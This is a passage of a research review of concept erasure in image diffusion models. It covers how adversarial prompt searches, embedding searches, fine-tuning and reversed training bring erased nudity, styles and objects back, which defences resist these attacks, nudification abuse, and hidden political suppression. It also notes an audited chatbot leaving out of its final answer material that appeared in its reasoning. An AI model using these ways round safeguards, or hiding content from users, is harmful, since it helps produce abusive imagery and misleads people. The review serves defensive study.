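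The embedding search has a similar weakness. It learns from several example pictures, and *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the technique can represent objects a model never saw in training. A high score could therefore reflect information the search added as well as what the model kept. The best control would be a model that had never seen the concept, but the study did not include one. The nearest substitute is the low scores for gradient ascent. They show that the probe does not succeed on every model, though the model erased this way is also worse at generating images in general.

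### Fine-tuning brings concepts back

All the probes so far leave the model's parameters unchanged. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, instead trained the erased models a little further. They erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE, then tried to restore each object in two ways, by training on a few pictures of it and by running ESD's training in reverse.

| | Unmodified model | After erasure | After training on pictures | After reversed training |
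|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

The figures are the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object. ESD had removed the objects almost completely, and reversed training restored them to slightly above their original rate. In the one case the researchers timed, either kind of training took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card.

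Liu and Zhang conclude that the concepts had been dormant all along, but their results for training on pictures don't fully support this. Fine-tuning is designed to teach a model new things, such as the look of one particular alarm clock, so the erased models may have learned some of what came back afresh. The results for artistic styles suggest this. On Liu and Zhang's measure of similarity to Caravaggio's style, the unmodified model scored 0.23, the model erased with ESD 0.10, and the model retrained on pictures 0.97. A model that had only recovered its old ability should have scored near 0.23. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test whether an erased model learns the concept faster than a model that never had it.

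Whether an erased model still contains the concept makes little difference to someone releasing open weights, because either way a user can restore it with a few pictures and a few minutes of training. Gandikota and colleagues were right in 2023 that users cannot switch ESD off like a filter, but undoing it takes little extra work. A closed service is much less exposed, since its users cannot train the model unless the company lets them.

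The concept may even return without anyone intending it. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an erased concept reappeared after fine-tuning on unrelated data. Someone who fine-tunes an erased model to draw furniture could therefore unknowingly weaken its protection and then share the model.

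### Training against adversarial prompts

The earliest systematic reply to the probes was AdvUnlearn, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It borrows adversarial training from image classification. A program looks for an input that makes the current model draw the erased concept, the developer trains the model to resist that input, and the two steps repeat. Each update reduces

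loss = erasure error on the input found + γ × change in the model's predictions for harmless prompts

The erasure error is the same as in ESD. The second term compares the model with a frozen copy of the original on harmless prompts drawn from a set of 243, and γ is the weight of that term.

The experiments on nudity show the second term's purpose and its drawback. The team used a text search as the probe and measured general image quality by FID, where lower is better.

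| Model | Probe succeeds | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial training | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| The same, with harmless prompts added | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| The same, applied to the text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

Adversarial training alone made the model harder to probe but made its images worse. Adding harmless prompts to the training restored image quality but lost most of the added resistance. The researchers avoided this tradeoff by training the text encoder instead of the denoising network. Resistance alone is easy to achieve in the text encoder. Plain ESD applied there cut the probe's success rate to 3.5%, but image quality suffered, with FID rising to 59.1.

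AdvUnlearn protects best against inputs that someone could type. The embedding search, which isn't limited to such inputs, still recovered nudity in 39% of cases, Van Gogh's style in 28% and four kinds of object in 24% to 48%. The trained text encoder can also be plugged into other models. It cut the text search's success at recovering nudity from 96% to 16% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative, but only from 90% to 61% in DreamShaper, a more distant model. In open-weight models, users can also easily replace the trained encoder and so remove its protection.

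### Making prompts indistinguishable

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also trains only the text encoder, but without searching for adversarial inputs. It uses 50 prompts for nudity, written with a language model, and pairs each with five harmless prompts for a similar scene. It trains a small second network, the discriminator, to classify prompts as nude or harmless from the encoder's output, and trains the encoder to make the discriminator fail. A second term in the encoder's training keeps the encodings of the harmless prompts close to the originals.

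The reasoning behind this rests on an inequality:

risk(concept prompts) ≤ risk(harmless prompts) + g

Risk is the probability that a picture shows the concept. The gap g is the share of concept prompts that a classifier flags minus the share of harmless prompts it flags, using the classifier from a suitable family that makes this difference largest. The risk for concept prompts is at most the risk for harmless prompts plus g. For example, if harmless prompts lead to nudity 1% of the time, and the best classifier flags 30% of concept prompts and 10% of harmless ones, then g is 0.2 and concept prompts lead to nudity at most 21% of the time. If no classifier in the family can separate the two groups, g is 0 and the risk for concept prompts is no higher than for harmless ones.

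The inequality holds on average for prompts like those in the comparison. It doesn't guarantee anything about specially constructed prompts, so those have to be tested by experiment. On three published collections of adversarial prompts, nudity appeared in 92.6% of the pictures from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, 32.6% after ESD, 1.4% after AdvUnlearn and 1.1% after TEA. TEA also reduced quality slightly less than AdvUnlearn on both of the paper's measures, and it took about five seconds to train, compared with 15 hours for AdvUnlearn.

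On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a much newer model, TEA cut the rate from 42.8% to 7.5%. The encoders trained for that model also cut the rate on FLUX from 66.2% to 24.5%, without further training. Some of the remaining cases were false alarms, where the nudity detector reacted to the bare shoulders or midriffs of clothed people. For the collection with the most failures, the detector flagged 48.1% of FLUX's pictures after erasure, and a second automatic judge flagged 16.5%.

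TEA leaves the denoising network unchanged, so in Lu and colleagues' terms it is purely avoidance. It makes the concept very hard to reach through a prompt but doesn't block routes that bypass the prompt. Farashah and colleagues also don't consider users who change the model's parameters.

### Changing what the network draws

Two other methods from 2026 target the denoising network itself. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with pictures that contain the concept and uses an image editor to make a matching version of each without it. For example, the editor makes a Van Gogh scene realistic, replaces a celebrity's face with an invented one, or adds clothes to a nude. The method then trains the network to turn a noisy copy of the original picture into the edited version.

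The network normally learns to predict the noise in a spoiled picture. Here it sees the spoiled source picture, z_t, but its target is the noise that would have to be removed to leave the edited one:

target = (z_t − √α_t · z_edited) / √(1 − α_t)

For one number on the grid with α_t = 0.64, the two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6. If the source value is 1 and the noise is 0.5, the spoiled value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If the edited value is 0, the target noise is 1.1 / 0.6, or about 1.83, instead of 0.5. Removing that much noise leaves 0, the edited value.

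The network learns this target both with the prompt and with an empty one. A probe that uses reference pictures of the concept instead of text recovered Van Gogh's style 66% of the time after training with the prompt alone, and 2% after training with the empty prompt alone. Training with both reduced this to zero but raised FID from 14.0 before erasure to 22.0. Adding a term that keeps the model's predictions for the edited pictures close to the original model's brought FID down to 14.7.

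The same text-free probe was hard on the earlier robust methods:

| Concept | Unmodified model | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 76% | 68% | 46% | 0% |
| One celebrity | 100% | Not tested | 94% | 6% |
| Nudity | 42.4% | 44.9% | 47.5% | 0% |

For nudity, AdvUnlearn and STEREO did no better against this probe than a model with no erasure, though both had blocked almost all ordinary prompts and text searches. VisualErase also had a slightly lower (better) FID than STEREO for all three concepts, so more robust erasure does not have to reduce image quality.

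Xiang and colleagues tested VisualErase with a text-free probe they developed themselves, and other teams may find inputs against which it works less well. They tested only one style and one celebrity, and ran every test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method needs pictures of the concept (109 for nudity), which rules it out for erasing sexual images of children.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, put the weakness of earlier methods down to where they act. The cross-attention matrices that UCE edits hold only 2.2% of the denoising network's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Much of the drawing happens elsewhere, including in the self-attention layers, through which parts of the picture influence one another. Their method, AVCE, searches around the concept's embedding for inputs that still revive it and applies a closed-form edit to cross-attention at the weakest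 point. It then shrinks the self-attention matrices along the directions in which the concept shows up:

W_new = W (I + κΣ)⁻¹

Σ records how strongly the concept appears in each direction, and κ sets the strength of the edit. In the earlier two-number example, the matrix was (3, 5). If the concept appears only in the first direction, with a strength of 3, and κ is 1, the edit divides the first number by 1 + 3 and gives (0.75, 5). Fine-tuning then removes traces of the concept that remain after the edits.

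One test of AVCE erased ten objects at once from SDXL. A classifier recognised the objects in 87% of the original model's pictures and in 8% of those made after erasure. Three adversarial probes brought the objects back in 15% to 17% of cases, compared with 68% to 80% for STEREO, another erasure method. FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, rose from 11.9 to 14.9, much as it did with the other methods.

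The paper's audit, like the completion probe, has the erased model finish a noisy picture of the concept, here without a prompt. A classifier's average confidence that the result showed the concept was 0.62 for STEREO and 0.18 for AVCE. AVCE's training uses signals modelled on this audit, so the comparison favours AVCE. The paper's other audit score is hard to interpret because the researchers define it as similarity to the original picture of the concept but treat a high value as a sign of removal.

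### Robust methods and fine-tuning

None of this shows that robust erasure survives further training. Farashah and colleagues exclude this from their claims, Deng and colleagues say they did not test it, and Xiang and colleagues report no test of it. *Erased but Recoverable* criticizes the field as a whole for the same lack of testing.

The same caution applies to CeFlune, Li and colleagues' erasure method. It compares how each part of the network responds to a prompt for the concept and to an empty prompt, and retrains only the parts that respond differently. Among the erasure methods they compared, CeFlune had the lowest average failure rate under five kinds of adversarial probe. All five search for inputs and leave the parameters unchanged, so this ranking does not show how well CeFlune withstands retraining. A developer who plans to release the weights has to test resistance to adversarial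 inputs and resistance to retraining separately.

### Nudity and newer models

Lu and colleagues tested churches, golf balls and Picasso but not nudity, so their percentages may not apply to it. They also say that abstract concepts such as violence were outside the scope of their study. Zhang and colleagues found nudity harder to keep erased than objects or styles. Training only the first layer of the text encoder was enough to resist the text search for objects and styles, but nudity needed many more layers. Even then, the text search brought nudity back in 21% of cases, compared with 2% for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches. Under the embedding search, the difference largely disappeared, and nudity came back less often than parachutes.

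Assuming that these results hold for newer models is even riskier. When Deng and colleagues used eight older methods, including AdvUnlearn and STEREO, to erase ten objects from FLUX, a classifier still recognised the objects in 76% to 86% of pictures made from ordinary prompts, compared with 89% for the unmodified model. The methods erased so little that it hardly makes sense to ask whether the model kept hidden knowledge of the objects. The older methods might do better with careful adaptation, since the team mostly ran them with their recommended settings. Erasing ten objects together is also harder than erasing one.

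Adapting erasure methods to newer models has been slow. Li and colleagues checked 22 earlier methods and found that only six had results or official code for Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. AdvUnlearn and STEREO were not among the six.

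## Does erasure hold when the user starts from an existing picture?

Most erasure methods change how a model responds when the prompt names the concept. But someone editing a picture may never name the concept, because the picture already shows it. In *ACE: Anti-Editing Concept Erasure*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used ESD to erase Pikachu from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then gave the model an existing picture of Pikachu and asked only for sunglasses. The model still returned Pikachu in sunglasses.

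ESD mainly trains the model's prediction for the word "Pikachu". A request for sunglasses uses two other predictions, one for "sunglasses" and one for no prompt at all, so nothing steers the result away from the Pikachu in the original picture.

### Training the unconditional prediction

The researchers' remedy, ACE, is unrelated to the closed-form method of the same name. It keeps ESD's training for the concept's name and adds training for the unconditional prediction, which guidance uses whatever the user types. The new target is

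target = unconditional + η × (concept − unconditional)

where "concept" is the original model's prediction for the concept's name. ESD's formula has a minus sign where this has a plus, so ACE moves the unconditional prediction towards the concept. This looks like a mistake until one rearranges the guidance formula:

prediction = w × conditional − (w − 1) × unconditional

When w is above 1, the unconditional prediction counts negatively. Guidance therefore pushes the picture away from whatever training has added to it.

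Suppose that raising one number in the model's prediction moves the picture towards Pikachu. The unconditional prediction for this number is 0.2, and the prediction for "sunglasses" is 0.3. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95. If the prediction for "Pikachu" is 0.5 and η is 1, training raises the unconditional prediction to 0.5. The same request then gives 0.5 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −1.0, which pushes the picture away from Pikachu even though the user never mentioned the character.

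This works only if the prediction for "sunglasses" stays at 0.3. If training also raised it by 0.3, the result would be 0.5 + 7.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 1.25, and the edit would favour Pikachu more than before. Wang, Wei and colleagues say that training on a small set of examples tends to change other predictions in this way. ACE therefore includes a term that keeps the model's predictions for a list of related characters close to their original values.

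Another difficulty is that Pikachu shares features with other cartoon characters, and guidance would push those features out of every picture too. To limit this, each round of training picks a related character at random and subtracts part of its direction:

target = unconditional + η × (concept − unconditional) − η_p × γ × (related − unconditional)

Here η_p sets the strength of the correction. The factor γ is the CLIP score between a picture of the target and the related character's name, divided by the score between the same picture and the target's own name.

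Suppose a prediction has two numbers, the first for Pikachu's own features and the second for a general cartoon look. Naming Pikachu adds (0.3, 0.3) to the unconditional prediction, and naming Snoopy adds (0, 0.3). If both strengths are 1 and γ is 0.8, the unconditional prediction moves by (0.3, 0.3) − 0.8 × (0, 0.3) = (0.3, 0.06). Guidance multiplies this by −6.5, so the picture moves by −1.95 on Pikachu's features but only −0.39 on the cartoon look. Without the Snoopy term, both would move by −1.95.

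### How well ACE blocks edits

Wang, Wei and colleagues erased characters such as Mickey Mouse and Sonic the Hedgehog one at a time. They report results for ten characters, though their list names Elsa twice. They generated 15 pictures of each character with Stable Diffusion 3. They then used the editing method LEDITS++ with the erased models to add accessories such as hats and sunglasses, and tested pose changes with a second method, MasaCtrl.

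The table shows CLIP scores, which measure how well the resulting image matches the character's name. In the first three columns, a lower score means more thorough removal. The last column covers characters that should not have been erased, so a higher score is better.

| Method | New picture from a prompt | Adding accessories | Changing pose | Adding accessories to other characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
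| Unmodified model | 0.301 | 0.308 | 0.312 | 0.308 |
| ESD | 0.227 | 0.306 | 0.293 | 0.307 |
| SPM | 0.239 | 0.302 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| MACE | 0.250 | 0.303 | 0.297 | 0.304 |
| RECE | 0.176 | 0.300 | 0.238 | 0.303 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.166 | 0.310 | 0.245 | 0.311 |
| ACE | 0.175 | 0.274 | 0.196 | 0.303 |

The five older methods lowered the scores for new pictures but had almost no effect when the user added an accessory to an existing one. Some did better on pose changes, probably because those instructions named the character and so triggered the erasure.

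ACE did best on both kinds of edit, but its score of 0.274 for accessories is still fairly high. New pictures made after ACE removed the character scored 0.175, so the score for accessory edits fell only about a quarter of the way from the unmodified model's score to that level. The average doesn't show whether a quarter of the edits lost the character completely or all of them lost a little of it.

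AdvUnlearn, by contrast, scored high because it returned the pictures almost unchanged, without the sunglasses. Its edited pictures differed from the originals by only 0.011 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, compared with 0.063 for the unmodified model. This counts as a leak under the CLIP score, but it is harmless because users only get their own picture back. However, AdvUnlearn also blocked nearly all edits to the other characters.

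ACE did little harm to permitted edits. The score for other characters fell from 0.308 to 0.303, the same as with SPM and RECE. New pictures of other characters still matched their names well, scoring 0.295 compared with 0.301 before erasure, although ACE changed the look of those pictures more than SPM or MACE did.

The researchers also added ACE's parts one by one. ESD's training alone gave a score of 0.301 for accessories. Training the unconditional prediction lowered it to 0.285, and holding the predictions for related characters steady lowered it to 0.274. The correction left that score unchanged but raised the score for other characters in new pictures from 0.254 to 0.295. It therefore protected those characters without making edits easier.

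The tests on artistic styles covered only newly generated pictures, not edits to existing paintings. ACE lowered the CLIP score for the erased style from 0.310 to 0.160, the lowest of the six methods, and kept the score for other styles at 0.303.

To test nudity erasure, the team first generated pictures from 856 I2P prompts labelled as sexual. NudeNet detected 850 body parts in the original model's pictures, 211 after ESD, 186 to 189 after SPM, MACE and RECE, 52 after AdvUnlearn and 39 after ACE. Excluding feet, armpits and bellies, ACE and AdvUnlearn had almost the same count, 21 and 20, compared with 356 for the original model. Adversarial prompts brought nudity back in 20% of attempts with ACE and 17% with AdvUnlearn, compared with 49% to 80% for the other methods.

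### A supplied picture can carry the concept through

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team, found the same gap with ordinary objects. Many editors begin with inversion, which runs the denoising process backwards to find noise from which the model can rebuild the user's picture. The study erased ten concepts, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested whether the model still produced them from noise found this way. The table shows how often a detector found the erased object.

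| | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| New picture from an ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Inverted picture, no text | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted picture, no text, with IRECE | 35.1% | 54.4% | 42.2% |

The high rates show that erasure fails to remove an airplane from a picture that already contains one. Even when the text named the object, which should have triggered the erasure, the object survived more than half the time with every method. As with earlier probes that supplied part of the concept, the rates are weak evidence of whether the model could still draw an airplane by itself.

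IRECE, the team's addition, acts partway through generation. It uses cross-attention to locate the erased object in the unfinished picture, replaces that area with fresh noise and lets the erased model fill it in. Like other steering methods, it suits hosted editors better than open-weight models.

Weng and colleagues did not test ACE, and it might do no better than the methods they did test. With no text, the conditional and unconditional predictions are identical, so guidance has no effect and the model follows the unconditional prediction, which ACE has moved towards the concept. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this change raises the risk of the concept appearing in pictures made from the unconditional prediction.

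### Using pictures to train the erasure

Several newer methods learn from pictures of the concept as well as from its name. One is Co-Erasing, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*. They found that adding images to ESD's training made it considerably better at erasing nudity.

*Beyond Text Prompts* describes a more elaborate version, TICoE. A language model first writes many descriptions of the target, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for churches. Each round of training blends their embeddings in random proportions:

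blend = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

The weights are non-negative and add up to one, so the blend stays between the descriptions. For example, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) give (0.9, 0.2). The method also generates reference pictures of the target concept and feeds them to the network at several sizes, which should help it separate the concept from things that only look similar. It then uses a training target like ESD's.

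The researchers erased guns from the model, then tried to bring them back with two kinds of adversarial prompt. They also checked whether the model could still draw a camera.

| Method | Guns returned, first kind | Guns returned, second kind | Cameras still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | Not applicable | Not applicable | 93% |
| ESD | 20% | 47% | 68% |
| UCE | 36% | 8% | 87% |
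| Co-Erasing | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| TICoE | 2% | 4% | 92% |

Co-Erasing blocked guns fairly well but lost more than half of the cameras, while TICoE kept nearly all of them. The varied descriptions may have mattered more than the pictures. The first kind of adversarial prompt succeeded 38% of the time without the blended text, compared with 16% without the part that processes the reference pictures.

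These tests all used text prompts. TICoE still trains only the model's prediction when given a description of the target, so, like ESD, it probably does not block an edit that never mentions the target. VisualErase, by Xiang and colleagues, comes closer to covering such edits because it also trains the prediction for an empty prompt. Its training on edited pictures resembles an editing task, but they evaluated it as a text-to-image model.

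### What erasure can do about nudification

In the Pikachu example, the unwanted concept is in the picture and the text is harmless. In nudification, the photograph usually shows a clothed person and the request for nudity is in the text, where erasure can act on it.

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested this by applying their erasure method, ACE, to an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion. They used 200 AI-generated pictures of clothed men and women and 20 different editing texts. NudeNet made 30 detections per 100 pictures before editing. This rose to 81 after editing with the unmodified model, 56 with SPM, 40 with ACE and 38 with AdvUnlearn. ACE prevented about 81% of the added exposure and AdvUnlearn about 85%, although AdvUnlearn gave no protection against the accessory edits.

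Protection was weaker for women, who make up most of the victims. ACE prevented about 75% of the added exposure in pictures of women and 89% in pictures of men. The team tested only the three erasure methods it could transfer to the inpainting model, so there are no results for ESD, MACE or RECE.

Erasure can do much less about the person's identity, because the photograph supplies it. Some researchers are trying to remove identities from portrait generators, which take a person's likeness from a photograph and place it in new scenes. *IREU* (2026) changes only the encoder, because altering the denoising network ties the protection to one generator. Removing identities one by one could help people who ask a company to block their likeness, but it wouldn't protect people the company doesn't know about.

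People can also try to protect the photograph itself by adding faint noise before posting it. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) reports the first tests of such methods against nudification, using 648 AI-generated pictures of clothed adults. Its defence score combines a nudity detector with a measure of exposed skin, and reaches 1 when neither finds anything. In the basic test, unprotected pictures scored 0.49, higher than pictures protected with PhotoGuard (0.33) or DiffusionGuard (0.42). A third method, DiffVax, scored 0.64 but left obvious noise in the pictures.

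The fourth method, AdvPaint, scored 0.95, but only when the noise was calculated for exactly the area that the abuser later changed, which a person posting a photograph can't know in advance. When the two areas differed, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.74.

Qiwei and colleagues write that there are currently no deployable technical countermeasures against AI-made NCII. Their results support this for noise added to photographs, but they did not test erased models. An erased inpainting model seems to prevent most of the exposure when abusers use it, but they can often choose another model.

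### Instruction-based editors

Most of this evidence comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion, sometimes with an editing method added. Very little published work tests erasure in models built to follow editing instructions, such as FLUX.1 Kontext, even though these are now among the easiest tools to misuse.

One obstacle to erasure is that FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 lack the separate cross-attention layers that UCE edits, according to *GEM* (2026). Batifol and colleagues also built FLUX.1 Kontext to process the user's picture and the picture it is making as one sequence. The concept can then enter through the user's picture, which text-based erasure was never trained to handle.

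ACE's approach could in principle work in any editor that subtracts an unconditional prediction, but it would need separate tests for a concept already in the picture and for one the instruction adds. Checks outside the model can have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues found that the editing services they tested did not consistently consider the text and picture together when deciding whether to allow a request.

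## Can editing and erasure methods themselves be turned to harm?

Erasure methods work whatever the concept is, so someone could use them to remove a politician from a model's output, or reverse them to strengthen nudity. Researchers have used erasure in reverse to strengthen concepts in the laboratory, but no published study seems to have found abusers doing so, and abusers have easier options. Providers have blocked political subjects in several image generators, though in the documented cases they appear to have used filters rather than erasure.

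### Running erasure in reverse

ESD trains a model to move away from a concept when that concept appears in a prompt. Reversing the sign in the same training can push the model towards the concept instead.

Some developers of erasure methods warn that their own work could be misused. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove many concepts at once. For each concept, the program finds the area of a picture where it appears and trains the model so that this area draws less on the concept's name. Related concepts, such as macaws and bald eagles, share one small LoRA, which the researchers designed to leave the broader category of birds intact. They warn that someone might run the method in reverse to amplify unwanted content, for instance to turn pictures of clothed people into explicit ones. They did not test this,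 and their experiments covered only generating new pictures from prompts, not editing existing ones.

A year earlier, the same lead author had given a similar warning in *CE-SDWV* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method that changes only the encoded prompt. The researchers say that someone could misuse the method to get nude pictures from innocent prompts, but they did not test this either.

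The closest laboratory evidence concerns ordinary objects. When Liu and Zhang ran ESD's training in reverse on models that ESD had altered, the models drew the erased objects slightly more often than the original model had. Another erasure method, Task Vector, begins by fine-tuning a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, so reversing the method is just fine-tuning.

### What would an abuser gain?

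Reversing a method like ESD mainly strengthens what a model has already learned, because the training targets are computed from the model's own predictions. An abuser whose model already generates nudity readily therefore gains little. Reversal also can't supply the likeness of a private person, which has to come from a photograph.

Reversed training would be most useful on a model from which a developer has erased nudity, but ordinary fine-tuning can also undo erasure. Reversed training needs no pictures of the concept, but this advantage hardly matters for adult nudity because such pictures are easy to find.

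Abusers can also choose another model. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee and Casper (2025) argue that a few image models made most AI-generated NCII possible. The models' developers had trained them on web data that included pornography and released the weights without sufficient safeguards. Kamachee and Casper see the same pattern in video, where a few open-weight models have become the main tools for photorealistic NCII.

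Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, give the best account of what abusers share. They collected 282,154 comments from 4chan threads devoted to making such images, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about AI-generated sexual content. The material covers 165 days in 2025. They analysed only the text and did not view any images.

On 4chan, 12% of the comments mentioned at least one resource for making or distributing the images. LoRAs came up most often, in 13,834 comments, followed by complete models in 10,009. The researchers found 156 LoRA files that targeted 141 female celebrities. On Reddit, 4.7% of the posts and comments (3,683) mentioned a commercial nudification service, and the researchers identified 54 such services.

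None of the study's 16 types of resource is an erasure method. A model made by reversing erasure would have counted simply as a model, so the study could have included a few without identifying them. But a LoRA can work with as few as 20 training pictures and modest hardware, so people have little reason to look for a more elaborate method. Fine-tuning had already produced the nearly 35,000 downloadable models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues counted.

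Many people on 4chan seem to lack skill more than methods. Of 17,702 requests for someone to make a picture, only 62 received one in reply. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers' software missed some replies and could not see private messages. People who can't get pictures from others have a reason to learn to make them, and some members teach them by sharing guides and answering questions.

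Medeiros and colleagues followed the few users who posted under a name and found 71 who began making images during the study. Of these, 40 (56.3%) had earlier been in contact with such a teacher. This suggests that teaching matters, but the researchers don't say how many of the users who never made images had also had such contact. The University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026) wrongly presents 56.3% as the share of teachers who helped newcomers advance.

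### Academic work on abuse forums

Abusers use academic research, but the evidence concerns methods for making images, not for erasing concepts from models. It comes mainly from *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of what was then the most prominent site for trading sexual deepfakes. According to Qiwei and colleagues, the study found that members shared a good deal of academic work and linked to code for deepfake tools that cited 43 academic papers. Many of the tools were modified copies of researchers' published code, or simple programs built around it.

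The 43 papers are those cited by the linked projects. The citations show that the people building these tools followed the research, but not how many of the papers contributed working code or how many members used it.

*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the developers of a popular open-source face-swapping program also built the site to encourage people to use their code. Some similar projects forbid sexual uses in their terms, but nothing in the software prevents them.

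According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), GitHub, the main site for sharing code, kept a well-known face-swapping project online. But in 2019, after users complained, it quickly removed software whose only function was to undress women in photographs. GitHub could justify the removal by that single purpose, whereas face-swapping also has harmless uses. By this test, erasure code is easier to defend than face-swapping code because its main purpose is protective.

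### Erasing political subjects

A developer can also use erasure to hide lawful subjects. When a filter openly blocks a request, the user learns that the subject is forbidden, but a model with the subject erased returns an ordinary picture without it. With a method such as UCE, the developer can also choose what replaces the subject, and could, for example, make requests for a protest produce pictures of a quiet street.

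Erasing many people at once no longer takes much work. Tu, Li and colleagues removed 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four sexual terms from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in about 18 minutes of training. The erased celebrities included Barack Obama and Bill Clinton, while George Bush and Jimmy Carter were among 100 people the model was meant to keep. A classifier recognised the erased people in 7.5% of the pictures that should have shown them, and the people meant to be kept in 83%. The researchers had no political aim and report only averages, not results for each person. But their experiment suggests that a provider could remove selected politicians and keep most of the others.

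In their impact statement, Tu, Feng and colleagues warn that erasure may suppress legitimate artistic or cultural expression, and that the choice of concepts to erase may harm some groups more than others. They recommend human oversight and openly reporting which concepts a developer has erased. An honest list would let users tell a deliberate omission from a failure of the model, but a government that wants to hide a subject has little reason to publish one.

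Governments can also require suppression. China's 2023 rules on generative AI ban content liable to incite subversion, threaten national security or harm the country's image, according to *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders. The Chinese technology company Baidu was already blocking political requests before then, according to The Decoder's *China's Baidu blocks political content for its image AI*. The Insider, a Russian news site, documented two more cases in 2023, one outside Russia.

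| Image generator | What it blocked | What happened to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's ERNIE, 2022 | Tiananmen Square, and some requests mentioning democracy or the Chinese flag | A message said that the request broke the rules |
| Midjourney, 2023 | Pictures of China's leader, Xi Jinping | The company could ban the user |
| Sberbank's Kandinsky, 2023 | Nude pictures of Vladimir Putin, then at least one of Dmitry Medvedev | A different picture appeared |

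Of the three, the Kandinsky case most resembles erasure. A Russian politician, Sergei Mironov, had asked prosecutors to investigate the generator because it drew the Russian flag in the wrong colours. The developers did not fix the flag, but on 26 April 2023 users who asked for a nude Putin began to receive a picture of the Russian flag, and about 20 minutes later they got meadows of flowers.

A company has good reason to block fake nudes of real people, but Kandinsky still produced such images of others, including Mironov. The service was therefore protecting a powerful man rather than applying a general rule. The developers probably used a filter, because they changed the result within minutes and the model could still draw Putin in other scenes.

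Mironov suspected political bias when he complained about the flag, but Kandinsky also got the French and Italian flags wrong, and other generators had similar trouble with flags. A wrong or missing subject in a picture therefore doesn't show whether the developer suppressed it or the model never learned to draw it.

No public case seems to show a provider or government erasing a political subject from an image model's weights. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because users would struggle to notice it. Audits of other kinds of model show how much suppression a simple test can miss. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, on 646 politically sensitive topics. DeepSeek returned an error or an empty answer for only 12 of them, but the researchers found substantial suppression in the answers it did give, such as material that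 appeared in its written reasoning but not in its final answer.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that describe pictures. In 21,708 trials with nine models, newer versions openly refused less often and more often gave descriptions that matched the Chinese state's position. Neither study shows that developers erased anything, since the bias could come from the training data or later training. Researchers who counted only refusals would have missed most of the bias.

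An audit of an image generator would therefore have to examine the pictures as well. For example, researchers could request images of similar public memorials in several countries and check whether the model consistently omits one. With an open-weight model, they could also compare versions or use probes to look for a suppressed concept.

Open refusals are much easier to document than erasure. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that every service tested except Midjourney rejected a request for a breastfeeding baby. All of them rejected prompts containing the word "nude", even one for museum visitors looking at a sculpture. If the developers had erased these subjects instead, users would have received pictures with something missing and might have blamed the model's quality.

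Someone who can edit a shared model's weights could also plant hidden or biased behaviour in it. *CE-SDWV* warns of a related danger, that innocent prompts can produce nude pictures.

### Should researchers publish their methods and models?

The best argument for openness is that outsiders often need the code and weights to discover that a safeguard doesn't work. For example, the erasure method RECE resisted Lu and colleagues' text search well but not their embedding search. People who could only type prompts into a closed service could not have run the embedding search, so they would have had a much better impression of RECE. Outsiders need the same access to look for hidden political erasure.

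Published code also helps other researchers build defences, and a lack of it may be one reason erasure has been slow to reach newer models. If abusers can already get what they need from ordinary fine-tuning, withholding erasure code would do little to stop them.

Qiwei and colleagues argue for more restriction, mainly on other kinds of research. They want only approved users or researchers to have access to models and fine-tuning techniques that are especially good at copying a person's likeness from a few photographs. They also question the open release of systems built for high-quality inpainting, one of the main techniques in nudification. Their strongest argument is that restricting ready-made tools makes abuse harder for people who can't build their own. The thousands of unanswered requests on 4chan suggest there are many such people. Kamachee and Casper's findings strengthen the case,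 because if a few models enable most of the abuse, the developers of those models could prevent a lot of it.

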